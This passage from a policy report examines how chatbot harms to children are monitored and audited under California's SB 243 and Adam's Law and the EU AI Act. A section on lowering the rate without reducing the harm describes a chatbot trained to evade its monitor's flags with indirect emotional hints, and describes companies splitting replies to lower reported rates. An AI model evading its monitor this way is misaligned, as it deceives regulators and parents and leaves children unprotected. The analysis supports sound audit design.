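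Other outside tests have the same limit. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) watched a parent's inbox while trained people entered prompts through the linked child's account. The prompts covered seven areas, including physical harm, health questions and fraud. This design can show which subjects produce alerts, but not the flags or the reviewers' decisions.

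After the launch, ChatGPT gave some kind of crisis resource in response to 88% of the suicide and self-harm prompts that warranted one, according to Common Sense Media. The chat model therefore usually recognized a problem, which makes it less likely that the messages were too subtle for any automated system to detect. But the monitor that triggers alerts may be a different model with a much stricter threshold, so the replies can't show whether it flagged the messages.

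An auditor could find the failure, even with an opaque monitor, if each conversation had a log of the monitor's score, the threshold, the time of any review, the reviewer's decision and the time of any notice. If the score was 0.20 and the threshold was 0.70, the auditor would know that detection had failed, but not why. Readable features would help explain why, just as named traits helped Nguyen and colleagues separate errors in the ratings from gaps in the traits.

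### What reviewers and parents need to know

OpenAI doesn't say whether its reviewers see a score, a category or the passages that led to a flag. This could matter a lot to a team with an hour to decide. The Raine family alleges that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. A score of 0.93 wouldn't show a reviewer where to start in a log that long. A labeller like the one Moore and colleagues used, which copies out the words behind each label, would direct the reviewer to particular messages.

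Such help could mislead a reviewer who trusted it too much, since people who checked that labeller's flags for encouraging violence rejected most of them. Highlighted passages could also draw attention away from the rest of a conversation, which might reveal a joke or a fictional setting.

A company could measure both effects on past cases that a panel of clinicians had already judged. It would give half of its reviewers the score alone and the other half the score with the quoted messages, and compare their missed cases, false alerts and time per case. The cases should include many in which the monitor was wrong, because otherwise reviewers who simply agree with it would look as good as those who check.

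Parents have to act on much less information. The two notices that Common Sense Media received after the launch gave the general subject of the conversation but not its time, and OpenAI sent no further notice when the testers continued to write about the same subjects. A parent couldn't tell how recent the danger was or whether it had passed. Leaving out the transcript protects the teenager's privacy, but adding the time would reveal almost nothing more about the conversation and would help a parent judge how urgently to act.

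## California's companion chatbot laws and what a regulator can check

OpenAI wrote the rules for its alerts and can change them. California has now put some of these decisions into law. SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, covers how companion chatbots respond to suicidal users of any age. SB 1119, which he signed on September 10, 2026, adds much more detailed rules for users under 18. SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI.

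The legal definition of a "companion chatbot" depends on what a system can do. It covers AI that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. *SB 1119* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis of a June 2026 draft, names ChatGPT and Gemini as examples.

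### What SB 243 makes companies count

Under the official text, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), a companion chatbot may talk to users only if its operator has a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

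From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. They must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts and for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicide with users.

The number of referrals is hard to interpret without error rates. Suppose two companies each handle a million conversations a year, 1,000 of which involve suicidal thoughts, and each company reports 1,000 referrals. One company's monitor detects 900 of the 1,000 conversations and triggers 100 unnecessary referrals. The other's detects 300 and triggers 700 unnecessary ones.

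One sentence in the law seems to address this problem: "An operator shall use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." But the law doesn't define "evidence-based" or set a standard of accuracy. The annual report may contain only the listed items, which don't include the results of these measurements or the monitor's error rates. A company could describe its method as part of its detection protocol, but nothing clearly requires it to publish how well the method works.

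An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to disclose more, including how often they detected users' suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to undergo regular independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis. TechNet, a technology industry group, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that legislators removed the audits after companies objected to the cost and the risk of disclosing proprietary information.

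### What Adam's Law adds

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text of Adam's Law. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An app can usually rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. For browsers, Eichen and Leong report that proposed regulations allow methods such as estimating age from a face or checking identity documents, but not relying on users' own statements of their age. A company that excludes children must check ages and explain publicly how, but is exempt from most of the other duties.

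A company that lets children use its chatbots must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified one. The assessment covers physical, financial and severe psychological harm, violations of privacy, and discrimination. It has to summarize the test results for each type of harm, cite the public benchmarks and research consulted, and describe any other tests. If the company used only public benchmarks, it has to justify that choice. After the assessment, the company must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found.

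The final text ties the assessment to releases, although some summaries, including the one GovBuddy prints above the law, still describe it as annual. The June draft also required data from actual use, but the final text does not. A company can therefore complete the assessment using only test conversations, even if its live monitor has produced different results.

The law lists 14 kinds of behavior that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent when a chatbot talks to a child. They include:

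- claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human;
- expressing romantic interest, or claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support;
- using excessive praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context";
- discouraging breaks, or discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern;
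- encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or harm to others.

Several of these closely match entries in the 28-code codebook that Moore and colleagues applied to the logs of deluded users. The June draft banned "excessively sycophantic" responses. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called that definition subjective and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct. The final list is more specific, although people will still disagree about when praise is disproportionate.

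The law also requires a crisis protocol for when the operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to their own life or safety. The operator must then alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, connect the child directly with a crisis line, or do both. Alerts like OpenAI's are therefore one way to comply, but they aren't required. The duty depends on the operator's determination, so a monitor that misses a conversation doesn't trigger it.

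Independent auditors will check compliance every two years. They will also check, before release, any substantial modification that the company itself has assessed as increasing the risk to children. The table shows when the main duties begin.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | SB 243's crisis protocols and referrals |
| July 1, 2027 | SB 243's annual reports, and Adam's Law's risk assessments, crisis protocols and rules on chatbot behavior |
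| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of chatbots already available |
| January 1, 2032 | Audits for operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue |

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. The Attorney General can also ask a court to order changes. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over violations of the rules on crisis protocols, default settings and chatbot behavior. A claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

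### Measuring claims of sentience

Different monitors could provide evidence of whether a company complies with the rule against chatbots claiming to be sentient or capable of emotion. The law requires reasonable measures, so a single claim isn't automatically a violation. A company would want to show how often its chatbot makes such claims and what the company did about them.

Suppose a chatbot sends children a million replies in a month. The company gives an LLM judge a written definition of a sentience claim and has it quote the words behind each label. The judge flags 5,000 replies. People check 500 of those at random and confirm 300, or 60%. They also check 10,000 unflagged replies at random and find 10 claims that the judge missed. The company can then estimate the total:

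5,000 × 0.60 + 995,000 × 0.001 ≈ 4,000 claims, or 0.4% of replies.

The judge's recall is therefore about 75%. Because people found only 10 missed claims, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.35% to 0.48%. The company could also publish the kappa between its human raters to show whether they understood the definition the same way.

If the company instead used an opaque classifier with 85% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, measured on a separate sample labelled by people, it would flag about 4,400 of the same replies, or 0.44%. Correcting for its errors with the formula used earlier for rare behaviors gives (0.0044 − 0.001)/(0.85 − 0.001), again 0.4%. About 77% of the classifier's flags would be correct, compared with 60% of the judge's.

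Both estimates depend on people applying a written definition to a sample of replies, so a regulator who wants only a reliable rate has no reason to prefer the readable labels. The monitors differ more in what a regulator can do when it disagrees with the result.

| What the regulator wants to do | LLM judge with a codebook | Opaque classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the rate | Rerun the same judge and instructions on the stored replies, and have new raters check a sample | Rerun the same classifier and threshold on the stored replies, and have new raters check a sample |
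| Dispute the result | Challenge the definition, the quoted words or the human checks | Challenge the human labels, the test sample or the threshold |
| Get it changed | Require a new definition and a new check of its accuracy | Require a minimum recall on a new test set, which may mean retraining |

Suppose the chatbot often writes "I missed you" and the company's definition covers only explicit statements such as "I am conscious." A regulator could argue that "I missed you" claims a capacity for emotion. With the LLM judge, the regulator can find this gap by reading the definition, and the company can quickly rescore the stored replies under a broader one. With the classifier, the regulator would need the human labellers' instructions, or enough access to test such sentences itself. The company would probably have to relabel examples and retrain the classifier to produce a new rate.

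However, changing the definition doesn't guarantee that the judge will follow it. An order to detect at least 80% of the replies that match the broader definition, tested on examples the company hasn't seen, would be better than one that only changed the wording, and it would work for either monitor. In both cases, the company needs to keep version records so that auditors can check a monitor that changes.

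Flattery would be harder to measure. People agreed only moderately about praise in the test by Moore and colleagues, and the law also requires judging whether praise is excessive. Two careful teams could therefore report very different rates for the same chatbot, whichever monitor they used.

### Lowering the rate without reducing the harm

A company could also improve its figures without making the chatbot any better for children. If it split every reply into two shorter messages, the same 4,000 claims would be spread over two million messages, and the rate would fall from 0.4% to 0.2%. The rate also doesn't show whether 4,000 children received one claim each or 40 children received 100 each, and the second pattern is probably more worrying. Reporting the share of children who received repeated claims would expose both problems.

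Training the chatbot to avoid the monitor's flags is harder to detect. The chatbot might stop writing "I have feelings" but tell a child that the evenings are long without them. If the definition doesn't cover such hints, the measured rate could fall to nearly zero while children remain just as convinced that the chatbot cares about them. The same could happen with an opaque classifier, and an outsider would find it harder to guess which phrases it misses.

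There is little reason to keep this monitor secret, because the company with a motive to evade the measure already has the monitor. Anthropic, by contrast, has reason to hide details of its classifiers from users who want to evade them. Publishing the definition mainly helps parents and researchers find what it leaves out. A regulator would do better to keep some of the test conversations secret from the company, as *EUDAIMONIA* did, and to score them with a judge from another developer.

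A regulator could also measure the harm more directly, for example by asking a sample of children whether they think the chatbot has feelings. If the chatbot claimed to have feelings 80% less often but the children's answers didn't change, the rate of those claims would no longer be good evidence that children were being protected.

Brinsa (2026), in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*, argues that companies can't comply by filtering out banned phrases, because a chatbot can foster dependence over a hundred exchanges without any one response standing out. This argument is convincing for emotional reliance. A comforting reply may be harmless once, but not if the chatbot offers itself every night as an alternative to friends. The argument applies less to sentience claims, since a single message can clearly contain one. Monitoring whole conversations therefore matters more for some of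 the 14 behaviors than for others.

### Documented results, not readable reasons

Neither California law requires an interpretable monitor. SB 243 implicitly requires some method of detection, because an operator can't refer users to a crisis line without recognizing that they have expressed suicidal thoughts. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures against the listed behaviors. These measures could include training, testing before release or live monitoring, but the law doesn't require a company to explain why a monitor flagged a particular message.

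Under the audit provisions, an auditor's report must describe the company's policies, internal controls and steps to reduce risks, including documentation of how the company tested whether those steps worked. A company could meet these requirements more convincingly with a thoroughly tested opaque classifier than with a readable codebook that nobody had checked against human labels. The law sets no minimum recall or maximum rate for any behavior, so courts may eventually have to decide what counts as reasonable.

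Readable labels could still help a company defend itself. If a parent sued over a chatbot's claim to love their child, the company could show the definition it used, how it handled similar messages and when it corrected the problem. The same records could help the parent if they showed that the company had counted thousands of such messages and done nothing.

### Which EU duties reach chatbots

The EU's AI Act applies to ordinary chatbots mainly through Article 50, which requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI unless that is obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the Act's transparency duties took effect on August 2, 2026, whatever a system's risk category. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

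According to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained 2026*, the Act's bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The bans cover AI that manipulates people, or exploits vulnerabilities such as their age, in ways that cause significant harm. A chatbot that deliberately encouraged a child's dependence might fall under them, but a regulator would have to show more than a high rate of flattery.

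The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act, came into force on July 27, 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that it postponed duties for high-risk systems, a category that doesn't include most ordinary chatbots. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act is expected to apply.

An outsider can check the main duty in Article 50 of the EU AI Act by opening a chatbot and looking for the notice that it is an AI. The Act has no list of behaviors like California's, and it doesn't require chatbot companies to use monitors with readable reasons.

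### Privacy, trade secrets and access to conversations

Monitoring these behaviors can mean reading what children tell a chatbot in confidence. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) points out that social media companies have to infer people's vulnerabilities, while chatbot users may state them outright. The June draft of Adam's Law would have deleted children's conversations within 48 hours by default, which would have protected their privacy but left auditors little to check.

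The final law drops that rule. It bans companies from selling children's data and restricts other uses to a few purposes, including safety. It requires the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default, except for information needed to keep a child safe, so a monitor can still connect warning signs from different days. A company must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years once it has alerted a parent about a threat of self-harm, or knows that its chatbot's conversations led to a child's death or serious self-harm.

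The loss of privacy also depends on the behavior being checked. A company can count claims of sentience from the chatbot's replies alone, as Akpinar and colleagues did with similar behaviors. Reviewers usually also need the child's messages to judge whether praise is disproportionate or the child is becoming dependent.

Companies' main objection to audits concerns trade secrets. TechNet argued that outside audits are expensive, expose sensitive technical information and don't necessarily make products safer than good internal testing does. The law lets companies restrict note-taking and copying, require auditors to work on their premises and redact trade secrets from reports sent to the Attorney General. Those reports stay confidential, and the public gets only a high-level summary. These protections seem sufficient for most evidence about chatbot behavior, since a definition of a sentience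 claim and its error rates reveal little about how a company built its model. But the confidentiality prevents outside researchers from reproducing the results. The final law omits a provision in the June draft that would have given them access to anonymized audit data.

The hardest objection to answer is that auditors may never see the conversations. Belli notes that researchers can study a social media algorithm partly from the outside, by collecting public posts, but only the user and the company can see a chat. Adam's Law gives auditors "all documentation reasonably necessary", but doesn't mention conversations or direct access to the monitor. An auditor could argue that checking a reported rate requires a sample of the replies behind it, but the company could respond that its test records are enough.

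Outside testing with invented users is a partial substitute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites the tests that led Common Sense Media to rate ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" as a reason to require safety evaluations by law. Such tests can show that a failure happens, but not how often it happens to real children. Belli prefers European food law as a model, because it defines what is safe and lets public authorities take their own samples. Neither California law gives the Attorney General a routine right to sample conversations.

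A related law, AB 1405, deals with part of this problem. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires registered auditors to be independent of the companies they audit and to report any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. But auditors don't have to register until January 1, 2029, which is also the deadline for the first audits under Adam's Law, so many of those audits could be finished before these rules apply.

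Even later, the Attorney General might not learn of a gap. Companies have to send a summary of each audit, but it doesn't have to cover the limits on the auditor's access. Those would be in the full report, which the Attorney General can request only "for cause."
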